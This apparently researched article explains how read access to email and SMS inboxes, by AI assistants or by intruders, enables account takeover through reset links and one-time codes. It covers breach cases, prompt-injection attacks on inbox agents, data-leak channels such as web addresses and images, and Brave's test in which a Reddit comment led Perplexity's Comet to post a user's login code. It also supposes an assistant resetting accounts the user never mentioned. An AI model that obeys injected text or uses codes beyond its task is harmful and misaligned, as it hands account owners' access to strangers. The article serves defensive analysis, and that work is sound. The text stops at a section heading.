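# Read access to email and SMS inboxes as a route to account takeover

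## How email and text messages came to unlock other accounts

Account takeover occurs when someone gets into another person's online account without permission. Many intruders steal or guess the password, but others use account recovery, the procedure for restoring access to users who cannot log in. Most websites send a recovery link or short code to the owner's email address or phone, and anyone who can read that message can use it. Services have tolerated this weakness for more than twenty years, largely because few people besides the owner could read the owner's messages.

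People now connect AI assistants to their email and text message inboxes. They often grant read-only access, which lets the assistant see messages but not send, change or delete them. How much risk this carries depends on which other accounts the messages can unlock, and so on how account recovery works.

### One password reset, step by step

Suppose a woman forgets her password for an online shop, clicks "Forgot password?" and enters her email address. OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, a guide for developers from a software security non-profit, advises the shop to show the same reply, after about the same delay, whether or not the address belongs to a customer, so that strangers can't use the form to find out who has an account. The guide also advises the shop not to change anything on the account at this stage. Anyone who knows her address can make the same request, but if the shop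 follows this advice, the request alone only produces a message.

The shop's server then generates a token, a string of random characters long enough that no one can guess it by trying every value. A token of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If the shop texts a number instead, OWASP recommends 6 to 12 digits. Six digits give only a million possibilities, so the shop must also limit how many guesses it accepts.

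Next the server records which account the token belongs to and when it expires. Flavio Copes' *Recovery and operations*, part of a course for web developers, recommends that the token expire after 15 to 60 minutes and work only once. It also recommends storing only a hash of the token, a scrambled form that nobody can reverse. Paragon Initiative Enterprises, a software security firm, warns that an intruder who could read but not change the database might otherwise collect working tokens. A careful service therefore treats read access to its own records as a route into its customers' accounts. But it then emails the raw token to the customer, and the hash does not protect that copy.

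The token is part of a link. When the woman opens the link, the server looks up the token and, if it finds an unexpired match, lets her choose a new password. OWASP's procedure then cancels the token, notifies her that the password has changed, and either ends any sessions still open on other devices or asks her whether to end them. She logs in with the new password as usual.

The server takes whoever supplies the token to be the legitimate user, without checking who they are. OWASP's guide describes the user as having proved their identity by supplying the token, but this shows only that somebody could read a message sent to a certain address before the token expired. *Account Recovery (v3)* (Saxe, 2021), a reference article for people who build login systems, calls emailed and texted codes and links "bearer tokens" and compares them to paper concert tickets, which admit whoever is carrying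 them. *The 2FA Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter, 2025), a study of logins and password resets at 50 major websites, describes emailed codes and links in the same terms.

Some services check that the link is opened in the same browser that requested it. Simson Garfinkel (2005), in *Design Principles and Patterns for Computer Systems*, suggested doing this with cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser, and Saxe suggests also comparing the device and network address. The check helps against someone who finds a link that the owner requested, but not against an intruder who requests the link and opens it in the same browser.

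van der Horst and Seamons, in *Simple Authentication for the Web*, worked through this case for a login system of their own. Their server draws two random strings of equal length, a complete token C and an email share E, and computes a browser share U = E ⊕ C, where ⊕ compares the strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. E goes out by email and U goes to the browser as a cookie. Each share alone is random noise, and the server accepts only a pair that combines to give C. Someone who merely watches the mail therefore learns nothing useful. Someone who starts the login in the victim's name receives U directly, reads E in the victim's mail, and gets in.

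### Four kinds of message

Services send several kinds of message by this route, and the harm that a reader could do with each one differs.

Anyone who has a password reset link, or the reset code that some services send instead, can set a new password. The old password then stops working, so an owner who still uses the account will probably notice.

A one-time code can also serve as a second factor, a proof of identity that a service requires in addition to the password. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes an "out-of-band secret", which the service generates and sends to the user's device, from a "one-time passcode", which the user's own authenticator, such as an app, generates. App codes never pass through an inbox, so someone with read access to the inbox cannot see them. That person can see a code sent by message but cannot use it without the password. If the same inbox also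 receives the account's reset links, however, they may be able to reset the password and supply both proofs. Wang and colleagues found websites where two-factor login gave the same or nearly the same protection as a single factor.

Other services require only a one-time code to log in. The user enters an email address or phone number, then the code from the message. This code can look just like a second-factor code, with six digits and a warning not to share them, so reliably identifying which codes in an inbox are enough on their own to log in requires knowing how each service's login works.

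Sign-in links, also called magic links, also use a token. The server creates and checks it much as it does for a password reset, but logs in whoever has it without asking for a new password. If the account has a password, that password keeps working, so the owner has less to notice if someone else uses the link.

### Why services chose the inbox

The design spread because it was cheap and every customer already had what it required. Garfinkel (2003) named the practice in *Email-Based Identification and Authentication*, where an email address identifies the user and the ability to receive mail there proves the identity. The subtitle presents it as a possible alternative to public key infrastructure (PKI), in which trusted authorities issue digital certificates confirming who owns a cryptographic key. As van der Horst and Seamons summarise the argument, the wide use of email for this purpose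 was evidence that its risks were manageable, especially because the alternatives cost more than many websites could pay.

Garfinkel's thesis at MIT two years later shows how much work the alternative required of ordinary people. To get a free personal certificate from Thawte, a company that issued them, a user had to go through 26 steps, hand over a national identification number and answer at least five personal questions. Garfinkel found that the company had verified only the email address, which it could have checked by emailing a link. Garfinkel estimated from the certificates' serial numbers that about 160,000 were in force, and judged the attempt to certify individuals on the public internet a failure.

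Email-based recovery needed no such enrolment and no help desk. The thesis describes it as a self-service method that uses access to a system people log in to often to restore access to one they use rarely. A traveller who books two flights a year may forget the airline's password but remember the one for email. Amazon, Expedia and Gmail were already using this method.

Garfinkel also warns in the thesis that such systems make it easy for anyone with access to a person's email to compromise that person's other accounts. Garfinkel's remedy was to add challenge questions, such as a mother's maiden name. Saxe considers such questions suitable only as a last resort for the lowest-risk operations, because data breaches have exposed many of the answers and relatives know others. OWASP accepts them as an extra layer of security but never as the only one.

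Mozilla's *Verified Email Protocol*, a proposal from the maker of the Firefox browser, offered a way for users to prove to a website that they control an email address. It presented the wide use of email resets as an advantage, arguing that because most logins already allowed them, this proof amounted to a universal login for most of the web. Surveys that Wang and colleagues cite found email resets at 80 to 89 per cent of the websites studied.

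Saxe requires account recovery to be at least as secure as the normal login. A service that recovers accounts by email cannot guarantee this, because it does not run the inbox. If a customer protects a mailbox with a weak password, the service's strong password policy does little to protect the account. The service also cannot control which programs the customer allows to read the mail. Garfinkel's argument that experience showed the risks to be manageable has a related limit, because inboxes at the time were read mainly by their owners, mail companies and the occasional thief.

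Programs that read mail to log people in are not new either. Van der Horst and Seamons reasoned that if an email could get around a password, websites might as well use email for every login and drop the password. They built a browser toolbar that fetched the message and submitted the token, so users didn't have to check their mail each time. A login took about four seconds with a Gmail account and a second and a half with a less busy private one. The toolbar looked for one type of message and followed fixed rules.

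### When an AI assistant reads the messages

An AI agent is a system that uses tools, for instance to search the web or run code, as well as producing text. An assistant is an agent that a person or organisation has connected to an inbox. It is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and generates more. When a user asks for a summary of the week's mail, the software around the model fetches the messages and adds their contents, including any reset links, to the model's input. No fixed rule like the toolbar's determines what the model does with those links.

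The assistant accesses the mail through OAuth, a standard that lets one service give another limited access without the user handing over the mailbox password. The mail provider shows the user a page listing the permissions the app is asking for, which are called scopes. One scope may cover reading messages and another sending them. If the user approves, the provider issues the app its own credential, refuses any request beyond the approved scopes, and lets the user withdraw the grant later. Scopes protect only the mailbox. The mail provider does not run the shop where the woman has her account, and its consent page does not list the accounts that could be reset through her messages.

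A connector links an AI product to an outside service such as Gmail or Outlook. The user typically sets it up once and approves its scopes, and the assistant can then use it in later conversations. One assistant may have several connectors and a web browser. A read-only scope on the mail connector does not limit the other tools, so an assistant that cannot send email may still be able to post a message in a chat service or open a web address.

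Prompt injection is text placed in a message or web page that an AI system obeys as if its user had written it. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it is working on as one run of text, with no dependable barrier between instructions and content. For example, an email that looks like an ordinary invoice might contain an instruction for any AI reading it to find other messages and forward them. A person would find the instruction odd and ignore it, but a model does not reliably do so. Inboxes are especially open to this attack because anyone who knows the address can put text there.

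The consent page lists what the assistant may do inside the mailbox, but not which other accounts that access could open. The owner has to work that out before approving the request.

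## The steps from reading a message to holding an account

An assistant with read access to an inbox has not yet taken over anything. Before anyone gains control of another account through that inbox, five conditions must all hold:

1. The account is exposed: at least one of its recovery or login methods needs nothing beyond the readable inbox and facts an intruder can know.
2. Someone can make the service send the link or code.
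3. A person or program reads the message before the link or code expires.
4. The link or code reaches a party who will use it.
5. No further check stops the login.

Of these steps, the account owner can do least about the password reset request, because OWASP's procedure requires only a username or email address. OWASP also advises services to limit requests per account or add a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to screen out programs. These measures are intended to stop someone from flooding an inbox with thousands of messages, so they may not stop an intruder who needs only one.

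Exposure depends on the account's settings, which the owner can look up in advance. The service applies the further checks at the time, such as refusing an unfamiliar device or making the user wait. OWASP advises services to send people back to the ordinary login page after a password reset instead of logging them in automatically. If that page also requires a code from an app, an intruder who has reset the password still can't get in.

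A sign-in link gives an intruder only one session, so one who wants to return will try to add a login method of their own. Before a new method is added, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a login as strong as the account's strongest existing one or as strong as the new method will provide, whichever is weaker. A service that follows them won't let someone with only a reset password add a new two-factor method to an account that already has two-factor login. But if the account has only ever had a password, the reset password is enough to add the intruder's own passkey.

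### An assistant that acts by itself

Suppose the woman with the online shop account gives an assistant read access to her email, and the assistant can also use a web browser. She asks it whether her parcel has shipped. The shop's website requires a password, which the assistant doesn't have.

The account is exposed because the shop accepts an emailed reset link. The assistant can enter her address in the "Forgot password?" form, check her mail seconds later, and open the link itself before it expires. A same-browser check doesn't stop the assistant, because it uses one browser throughout. Only a further check, such as a second factor from an app on her phone, could stop it.

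No outsider is involved, and the assistant stays within its mail permission. If the user had asked it to get her back into the account, this would be useful. But the same tools would let it reset accounts she never mentioned, and whether it does so depends on the model and its instructions, not on the mail permission.

### An assistant that an email misleads

Suppose the assistant does nothing of this kind unprompted, but an outsider wants the shop account. The outsider enters the woman's address in the reset form, and the shop emails her a link that the outsider can't see. The outsider also emails her a prompt injection to make the assistant send the link. The account is as exposed as before and the reset is just as easy to request, but the outsider has to wait until the assistant next reads her mail.

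The link must also get from the assistant to the outsider. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison gives the example of an email that asks the assistant to forward its owner's password reset messages to a stranger and then delete them. A mail connector with only read access can't forward or delete messages. But in a demonstration for *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), an email led Google's Gemini assistant to open a web address containing the subject line of another message. If a service puts its one-time code in the subject line, this kind of leak gives the outsider the code.

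Misleading the assistant may be the easy step. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reports that prompt injections written for email agents succeeded in 74 per cent of controlled trials and needed fewer than two attempts on average to hijack a deployed app.

Further checks may help more here than against an assistant acting alone, because the outsider opens the link on their own device and network, which the shop has probably never seen used with this account. An assistant running on the woman's laptop uses her device and network.

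### A stolen token or a stored copy

The connector reads the woman's mail with an access token, a credential that her provider issued. Anyone who steals the token, from the AI company or from a computer running the assistant, can read her mail directly from the provider. The thief can request a password reset, read the message seconds later and use the link, so the takeover then depends only on exposure and the further checks. The theft bypasses the model, so training the model to ignore malicious instructions doesn't prevent it.

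This danger predates AI assistants. *Personal Information Leakage During Password Recovery of Internet Services* (2016) describes software that secretly intercepts an incoming email and sends it to a remote server, where an attacker extracts the code and resets the password. *Web password recovery* (2018) lists malicious software and unencrypted mail connections among the ways a stranger might obtain a reset email.

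*A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security* (2019) concludes that an attacker at the mail provider who can read a victim's email could get into the victim's account on a website, whichever emailed recovery method the website used. The worst websites emailed the customer's existing password, so the attacker could log in without changing anything. A reset changes the password and is easier to notice, although according to the study the owner might blame a website fault or their own memory, especially if the attacker deletes the email. A thief with a read-only token can't delete it, so it stays in the inbox for the owner to find.

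Stored copies of mail are usually less useful to a thief than the token. An AI product may keep message text in conversation histories, search indexes or logs. Copies from last month show which services the woman uses, but their links have expired, and they don't include the message sent in response to a new reset request. But if the product updates its copy every few minutes, anyone who can keep reading that copy is nearly as well placed as someone with the token.

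Some secrets in old mail don't expire. A service may issue a saved recovery code when a customer sets up an account, and the code works until someone uses or replaces it. NIST expects people to keep these codes offline, but an owner who emails one to themselves puts it in every copy of the mailbox.

### How long a code stays useful

Suppose a service sends a code that expires after L minutes, and an assistant checks the mailbox every T minutes. If the code is requested at a random time, the wait until the next check is equally likely to be any length from zero to T. The probability that the assistant reads the code before it expires is therefore L/T, or 1 if T is at most L.

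For a ten-minute code:

- An assistant that checks every minute always reads the code in time, with at least nine minutes left.
- One that checks every half hour reads it in time in 10 of every 30 cases, or one in three.
- One that checks once a day does so in 10 of every 1,440 cases, or about 0.7 per cent.

If the outsider needs two minutes to receive and enter the code, only eight useful minutes remain, and the last two figures fall to 27 per cent and 0.6 per cent.

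Many emailed or texted codes and links stay valid for more than ten minutes. NIST allows recovery codes to last up to 10 minutes if sent by text or voice call, and up to 24 hours if sent by email. Copes recommends that reset links last no more than an hour.

| Mailbox checked | 10-minute code | 60-minute link | 24-hour code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Every half hour | 33% | 100% | 100% |
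| Once a day | 0.7% | 4.2% | 100% |

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* forbids services from emailing codes for ordinary logins, but it allows them to email recovery codes. These codes let a locked-out user back in and can stay valid for a day.

An intruder who knows when an assistant checks the mailbox can time a reset request to match. If the assistant prepares a summary at eight every morning, a ten-minute code requested at 7:55 will still be valid when the assistant reads it. If the assistant checks every half hour on a schedule the intruder doesn't know, three requests ten minutes apart will ensure that one code is valid at the next check. A daily check at an unknown time would take 144 requests, which a service with sensible limits would block and the owner would probably notice. Infrequent checks therefore help protect short-lived codes, provided that outsiders can't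 predict or trigger the checks. They offer no protection against an assistant that requests the reset itself, or a thief with the access token, because both can read the mailbox at any time.

### An assistant with no way out

A reasonable objection is that an assistant that can only read can't take over an account. *Agentic Email* (2026), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes someone who runs an email agent with read-only access and no internet connection. The agent writes draft replies to a text file for a person to review, using plain text so that no instructions can hide in the formatting. According to the article, some risk remains, and this agent is much less capable than one with full access.

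*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by how easily people can reverse them, and puts reading first. Based on actions alone, it ranks a fully autonomous read-only agent as lower risk than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. But a footnote excludes data leakage and theft through cyber vulnerabilities, and the paper separately treats the data an agent can reach as a factor that can raise its risk.

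The objection is right about a sealed system, where a code that reaches the model can't leave and expires there, however many accounts the inbox gives access to. A prompt injection may still distort the assistant's summary, but it can't deliver the code to anyone. Sealing the model does not protect the access token, which must also be kept from thieves.

"Read-only" often describes only the mail connector, though. The objection holds only if none of the assistant's other tools offers a way out.

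### What counts as a way out

A way out is any channel through which a code or link that the assistant has read can reach a party who will use it. The channel can be very narrow, because a six-digit code has a million possible values and so contains slightly more information than four random letters.

An assistant can send out information in the address of a web page it requests, even when it seems only to be reading. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions to send out a secret from its input. The agent leaked the secret in about 89 per cent of 480 runs, and checks on its visible answer missed 95 per cent of the successful attacks. The model was small and the secret was already in its input, so the 89 per cent rate is a poor guide to current products. The finding about visible answers matters more, because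 someone reading only the summary could easily miss the leak. Splitting the secret across several requests also got it past simple filters.

Restricting which web addresses an assistant can open helps, but the restrictions can have gaps. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude could not open addresses it had made up, but could follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a website on which Claude spelled out a user's name, home city and employer, letter by letter, through the links it chose. Anthropic has since closed this gap. Search queries can also leak data. Willison describes an attack on the workplace app Notion in which its agent sent out private data as a web search.

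Links and images in an answer can also leak data. A link needs the user to click it, and a short-lived code may expire before then. An image usually loads as soon as the answer appears, and the request for it can carry data to whoever runs the server. Even a message sent only to the inbox's owner can leak data this way. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and that images in those messages could leak data when the user opened the emails.

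An assistant can leak a code through a reply, or anywhere else that it can write and an outsider can read. In attacks that Willison describes, agents leaked private information through a public code proposal and a customer support ticket. A shared note can also leak a code if the wrong person can open it. If the assistant's software logs the messages it fetched or the answers it gave, everyone with access to the logs can read the codes. Most of them will never use a code, but one person who does is enough. A daily log is too slow to expose a code that expires in ten minutes, but not one that lasts 24 hours.

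*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that a system of several agents can carry out composite actions that none of its members could perform alone. In an account takeover, one agent could read mail and write a summary, and another could use that summary while browsing the web. Each agent may look harmless when the owner reviews it separately.

A company may have to close many channels to stop data from leaving. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a setting for people who handle sensitive data that limits browsing to stored copies of pages, restricts images, and turns off ChatGPT's agent mode, deep research, file downloads for data analysis, and network access for code written in its Canvas editor. OpenAI still warns that risk may remain through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features. It rates reading from a trusted app as a lower-risk way for data to leave,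 but notes that the app can still be the source of the data an attacker wants.

### Two rules for judging a set of tools

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three is open to data theft, because an attacker can put instructions in the content to send the data out. An assistant that reads ordinary mail already has the first two, since the inbox is private and anyone can write to it. Adding a browser that can open any address gives it the third, even if the mail connector is read-only. Willison considers external communication generally the easiest of the three to remove.

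The trifecta covers only data theft, so it fits an assistant that leaks a reset link to an outsider better than one that uses the link itself.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to cover actions. It lists three properties: [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs, [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] it can change state (alter something outside itself) or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If it needs all three, a person should approve its actions, or there should be another reliable check.

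An assistant that only reads mail is an [AB] agent, which the rule permits. Adding a browser that can submit forms gives it [C], so it should no longer work unsupervised. Meta's own example is an email agent that may send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. In his series of posts *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because it covers changes of state, but objected that Meta's diagram labelled pairs of properties "safe". Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

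Meta's limit of two properties applies "in one session", so an assistant could read a code in one session, save it in a note and open the note in a later session that has web access. Each session may stay within the limit, but a code that remains valid long enough still gets out. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. In its example, an agent browses the web first, then loses outside communication before it opens private data. The opposite order would not be safe, because the mail would already be in the model's input when the web connection opened.

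Filtering by sender has a similar weakness. Meta suggests making an email agent [BC] by letting it process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. An owner might reasonably add their bank and favourite shops to that list. The filter would then keep out a stranger's instructions but let in the shops' reset links, which an assistant with a browser could still open by mistake or on its own initiative. Meta says the rule is not sufficient protection against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. Neither rule is designed for stolen access tokens, which let a thief read the mail regardless of what other tools the assistant has.

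Both rules assume that prompt injection remains unsolved, and newer results give some reason to doubt this. Willison reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios to mislead Anthropic's latest models as they worked on code in a mode that screens their actions automatically, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If all attempts on one scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is nearer 4 per cent. The real rate may be far lower, but an outsider can send as many emails as they like, and at 0.4 per cent, at least one of a hundred independent tries would succeed about a third of the time. Inbox assistants also face different attacks from coding agents. Willison still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do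 harm, and for an inbox that means stopping the assistant from sending data out or keeping the codes from the model.

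## Breaches in which reading messages was enough

Intruders were using other people's reset links and codes long before anyone connected an AI assistant to an inbox. In several well-documented cases, they broke into a company that sends or stores messages and needed only to read them, without accessing the owner's mailbox or phone.

### Reset emails read at the sending company

Like many websites, the discussion site Reddit paid another company, Mailgun, to send some of its account emails, including password resets. In December 2017, members of r/btc, a Reddit forum about cryptocurrency, began to find that someone had changed their passwords. Hacker Noon, a site for technology writers, collected their reports. Each victim had received a reset email and, a few minutes later, a notice that the password had changed, although nobody had opened the reset email. One victim's mailbox required a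 second factor, and its log showed no suspicious activity.

The article on Hacker Noon correctly concluded that someone was reading the emails on the sending side, but wrongly blamed a Reddit employee. Mailgun (2018) traced the breach to an intruder who had got into a Mailgun employee's account. The intruder obtained a customer's API key, the credential the customer's software uses to operate the service. According to The Next Web's *Reddit admits its email provider was hacked to steal Bitcoin Cash tips* (2018), Reddit said the intruder could read its reset emails but had no access to its systems or to any user's email account. Neither company reported that the intruder had sent or altered mail, so this is close to a pure case of read access.

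The intruder requested the resets and chose the victims. Gizmodo's *How a Reddit Email Vulnerability Led to Thousands in Stolen Bitcoin Cash* explains that many r/btc members held small sums with Tippr, a program for tipping other users in the cryptocurrency Bitcoin Cash. Tippr paid out to anyone who sent it a private message from the right Reddit account. It also announced each tip publicly, which made targets easy to find, and one user lost an account within two hours of receiving a tip. Tippr's creator estimated the thefts at $2,000 to $4,000. The first victim was a moderator of r/btc, and the intruder used the moderator's powers to redirect visitors to a rival forum.

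Reddit put the number of confirmed victims at fewer than 20 and moved its reset emails to its own server. One victim said the intruder got in despite the account having two-factor authentication on. Gizmodo does not explain how, but a service that logs people in automatically after a reset, which OWASP advises against, would allow this.

A second factor did stop a similar attack on the web hosting company ChunkHost in 2014. iTnews' *SendGrid hands customer to hacker* reports that an attacker took control of ChunkHost's account at SendGrid, another email-sending firm, by deceiving a SendGrid employee. The attacker switched on a feature that sent blind copies of outgoing messages to an outside address, then reset the passwords of two customers involved in Bitcoin. Both customers also used a phone app as a second factor, so the attacker couldn't log in. ChunkHost removed the attacker within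 20 minutes. The attacker did more than read messages, but changed the setting only to get copies of them.

The cloud computing company DigitalOcean had a similar breach in August 2022. Healy (2022), writing for the company, reports that someone had broken into the internal tools of Mailchimp, which sent DigitalOcean's automatic emails. From a single internet address, the intruder requested password resets for a small number of customers, and some of the resets succeeded. In the case that Healy describes in detail, the intruder changed the password but did not attempt the second factor when asked for it. Healy does not say how many accounts the intruder entered. An unfamiliar email address had also appeared on a routine email from Mailchimp, so the intruder may have been able to change DigitalOcean's Mailchimp account as well as read its mail.

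DigitalOcean could not see who was reading its mail at Mailchimp. The password resets stopped after 7 August, and DigitalOcean began to investigate only on the 8th, when its emails stopped arriving and a customer complained of a reset they hadn't requested. Mailchimp had suspended DigitalOcean's account without explaining why, and did not formally tell the company about the intruder until 10 August.

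### Codes visible in a text message console

In the same week, Twilio, a company that sends text messages for other businesses, disclosed that intruders had tricked their way into its internal systems. They could search its support console for a phone number and see the messages Twilio had sent to that number.

The messaging app Signal relied on Twilio to text users the code they need to register a phone number on a new device. That code is enough on its own unless the user has turned on an extra setting. Signal's *Twilio Incident* (2022) states that, for about 1,900 users, an intruder at Twilio could have seen either the code or the fact that the number was registered. The intruder searched for three specific numbers, and one of those three users reported that someone had re-registered their account.

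Whoever re-registered the number could send and receive messages as its owner. They couldn't read earlier messages, which Signal keeps only on the user's device, or recover the contact list, which requires a PIN the user chose. The extra setting, called registration lock, requires the same PIN during registration. Signal responded by unregistering all 1,900 users and making them register again.

The breach exposed 1,900 numbers and led to one reported takeover. The low total probably reflects the intruder's interests more than any protection the other users had, since the intruder seems to have wanted only three of the numbers and got at least one.

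Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, also used Twilio to text second-factor codes. Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine* (2022) concludes that the intruder already had usernames and passwords that people had earlier typed into phishing pages. The intruder used them to start logins, which made Okta text codes, and then looked for the codes in Twilio's console during the five minutes they were valid.

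The intruder searched for 38 phone numbers, nearly all linked to one organisation. They also tried the method on one unrelated account, got in and did nothing further. Okta found no evidence that the method worked on any other account outside the organisation, but does not disclose what happened within it.

Twilio's console also listed the 50 most recent messages sent for Okta, so the intruder could see codes belonging to people they had not searched for. Okta found no sign that the intruder used these codes. Using them would have been hard, because Twilio's logs did not contain the Okta usernames and the intruder may not have had the matching passwords. Someone reading a person's inbox can more easily tell which account a code belongs to, because the messages usually name the service and the owner's email address is often the username.

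### A support account that could view mailboxes

Email-sending firms and Twilio saw messages from particular services to many people. In 2019, intruders who had obtained a Microsoft support agent's login could look into individual customers' Outlook.com, Hotmail and MSN accounts, which receive messages from many services.

Microsoft told customers, in a notice quoted by SC Media (2019), that between 1 January and 28 March the intruders could have seen subject lines, folder names and the addresses of people the customers wrote to, but not the contents of any email. Cox, in *Hackers Could Read Your Hotmail, MSN, and Outlook Emails*, obtained a screenshot of a page in the support tool labelled "Email Body". Microsoft then confirmed that it had warned about 6 per cent of the affected customers that the breach had exposed their email contents, but did not say how many customers that was. It disputed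 a claim by Cox's source that the access had lasted at least six months. For the rest of the affected customers, the subject lines could still have exposed any one-time codes that services put there.

The source told Cox that intruders had used the access to help unlock stolen iPhones. This involves getting into the victim's email or Apple account to remove a lock that stops a thief from reselling the phone. Other victims said that intruders had emptied their cryptocurrency accounts. Jevon Ritmeester, whom Microsoft had notified of the breach, told the technology site Motherboard, which published Cox's report, that intruders had reset his password at the exchange Kraken and taken his Bitcoin. He put the loss at just over one bitcoin, then worth about $5,000. His Kraken account had a long, unique password but no second factor.

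These intruders did more than read messages. Ritmeester showed Motherboard a rule in his mailbox that forwarded any email mentioning Kraken to an outside address. Naked Security's *Crooks using hacked Microsoft email accounts to steal cryptocurrency* adds that the rule also deleted the email, and that he found the reset messages in his trash folder. Neither report explains how someone with access to a support tool could create such a rule, so the intruders may have had another way into the mailbox. Microsoft did not confirm the link between its breach and the thefts.

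The intruders needed only the contents of the password reset email to get into Ritmeester's Kraken account. Because of the mailbox rule, they didn't have to watch the inbox. The rule also hid the evidence from Ritmeester, who sometimes didn't check the account for months.

### Login emails that arrived at a help desk

The Belgian security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire joined the software company GitLab's internal chat without stealing a login, in a case he called "Ticket Trick". The chat ran on Slack, which let people join a company's private workspace if they could receive a link at one of the company's email addresses. SecurityWeek's *Internal Communications of Many Firms Exposed by Helpdesk Flaws* explains that GitLab gave its users unique gitlab.com addresses for reporting problems by email. De Ceukelaire asked Slack to send the link to his own reporting address "just to see what would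 happen", as he put it in a passage quoted in Bram.us' *Ticket Trick*. The link appeared in his list of reported problems, and he could then join the chat.

Other companies let people sign up to their support websites without proving that they owned the email address they gave. An outsider could sign up with the company's own support address and read the messages sent to it. Some companies had also used that address to open accounts on Twitter and elsewhere, so the outsider could read those accounts' reset links too. SecurityWeek reports that De Ceukelaire, who was testing for flaws, got into dozens of organisations. *Hello from the other side* (De Cremer, 2017) puts the number affected in the hundreds. De Ceukelaire reported the problem to some of the companies, and several of them paid him a reward.

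Slack responded by adding random characters to the addresses it sent verification emails from, which made them harder for outsiders to exploit. In 2024 a 15-year-old researcher, Daniel, got around this change. By then Slack let people log in through their Apple accounts, and Apple sent its verification codes from a fixed address. A flaw in Zendesk, a widely used help-desk program, let outsiders read other people's support tickets, including one containing an Apple code sent to a company's support address. Daniel could use that code to verify an Apple account in the company's name, then use the account to enter the company's Slack workspace.

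Daniel reports reproducing this at hundreds of companies and earning more than $50,000 in rewards from them. Zendesk at first rejected his report because the flaw relied on forged sender addresses, which its reward programme excluded. Two months after the report, in July 2024, it announced a fix, which included holding back Apple's verification emails so that they no longer became tickets. A company that searched its help desk only for emails from Slack would have missed the danger, because the code used to get into Slack came from Apple.

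### How far the cases apply to an assistant

The criminal cases most closely resemble the theft of an assistant's access token. The intruders at Mailgun, SendGrid, Mailchimp and Twilio could see new messages soon after the services sent them, and in most of these cases they clearly triggered the messages themselves. A thief with a token for someone's mailbox can also trigger messages and read them soon after they are sent.

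A thief who stole an AI company's tokens for reading users' inboxes could reach more accounts per victim than most of these intruders. Someone who reads Reddit's outgoing mail can take over Reddit accounts at most, but someone who reads a person's inbox can take over every exposed account that person has. If the company held tokens for 10,000 users with an average of 15 exposed accounts each, stealing all the tokens would put about 150,000 accounts at risk across many unrelated services. Reddit and DigitalOcean could protect their customers by changing how they sent their mail, but that would not help against a thief who reads the customers' inboxes.

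The cases are weaker evidence about an assistant misled by a malicious email. The human intruders read the messages themselves, so they did not need to get a code out through someone else's software. ChunkHost's attacker and the thieves in Ritmeester's mailbox did set up automatic copying, but an assistant with read-only access could not do that for an outsider.

The cases also don't show whether an assistant would request a reset and use the link without being told to, since people made that choice in all of them. An assistant on the owner's computer would also be harder to spot than these intruders. Okta noted that its intruder almost always logged in from a device and network the account's owner had never used.

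The small numbers of victims may not carry over to automated attacks either. The intruders looked for particular people or for accounts with money in them, and much of the work seems to have been manual. A program that could read an inbox and operate a browser could try every service it found there with little extra effort, although that wasn't tested in any of these cases.

The known cases are the ones that somebody noticed. Reddit users received notices that their passwords had changed, a DigitalOcean customer complained, and Ritmeester found that his password no longer worked. Okta found the intruder's one test login only by searching its records after Twilio warned it. Takeovers through sign-in links or login codes leave the password unchanged, so they would have been easier to miss.

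## What AI agents with inbox access have done in tests

In the breaches, people read the messages and decided how to use them. Researchers have since tested AI agents in the same position. Three teams reported tests in which a one-time code or sign-in link in the owner's inbox let an outsider into an account, or let the agent lift a limit its owner had set. In some tests, an outsider's text misled the agent. In others, there was no outsider, and the agent used a code without being asked.

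### A login code posted on Reddit

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can open pages, click and type in the browser where the user is logged in to email and other services. In July 2025, a researcher at Brave, which makes a rival browser, tested how the assistant handled text written by strangers.

The test that Chaikin and Sahib describe in *Agentic Browser Security* began with a Reddit comment containing instructions for any AI that read it. A user opened the page and clicked a button asking Comet to summarise it. The user did nothing else. Comet looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and started a login to Perplexity with that address, so Perplexity emailed a one-time code. Comet then opened Gmail, read the code, and replied to the Reddit comment with both the address and the code, which were enough to log in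 to the user's Perplexity account.

This outsider had an easier job than one who has to request a reset and then wait for an assistant to check the mail. The comment could work on anyone who asked Comet to summarise the page, so the outsider didn't need to choose a victim or know an address. Comet itself requested the code and read it straight away, so a short expiry time offered little protection until the code appeared on Reddit. After that, the outsider had to use the code before it expired, and any other reader of the thread could use it too.

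Chaikin and Sahib describe a single working demonstration, so they give no success rate. Brave had an interest in the result because it was developing a similar assistant, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and introduced a first fix on 27 July, two days after Brave reported it. A retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. On 13 August the attack appeared to have stopped working, and Brave published its account a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed the problem, and Brave reported it again.

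In a comment on the test, also titled *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), Willison doubts that anyone can build such a browser assistant safely. Brave's suggested remedies included separating the user's instructions from the contents of the page, but Willison objects that nobody had found a reliable way to do so.

### Three accounts through one email

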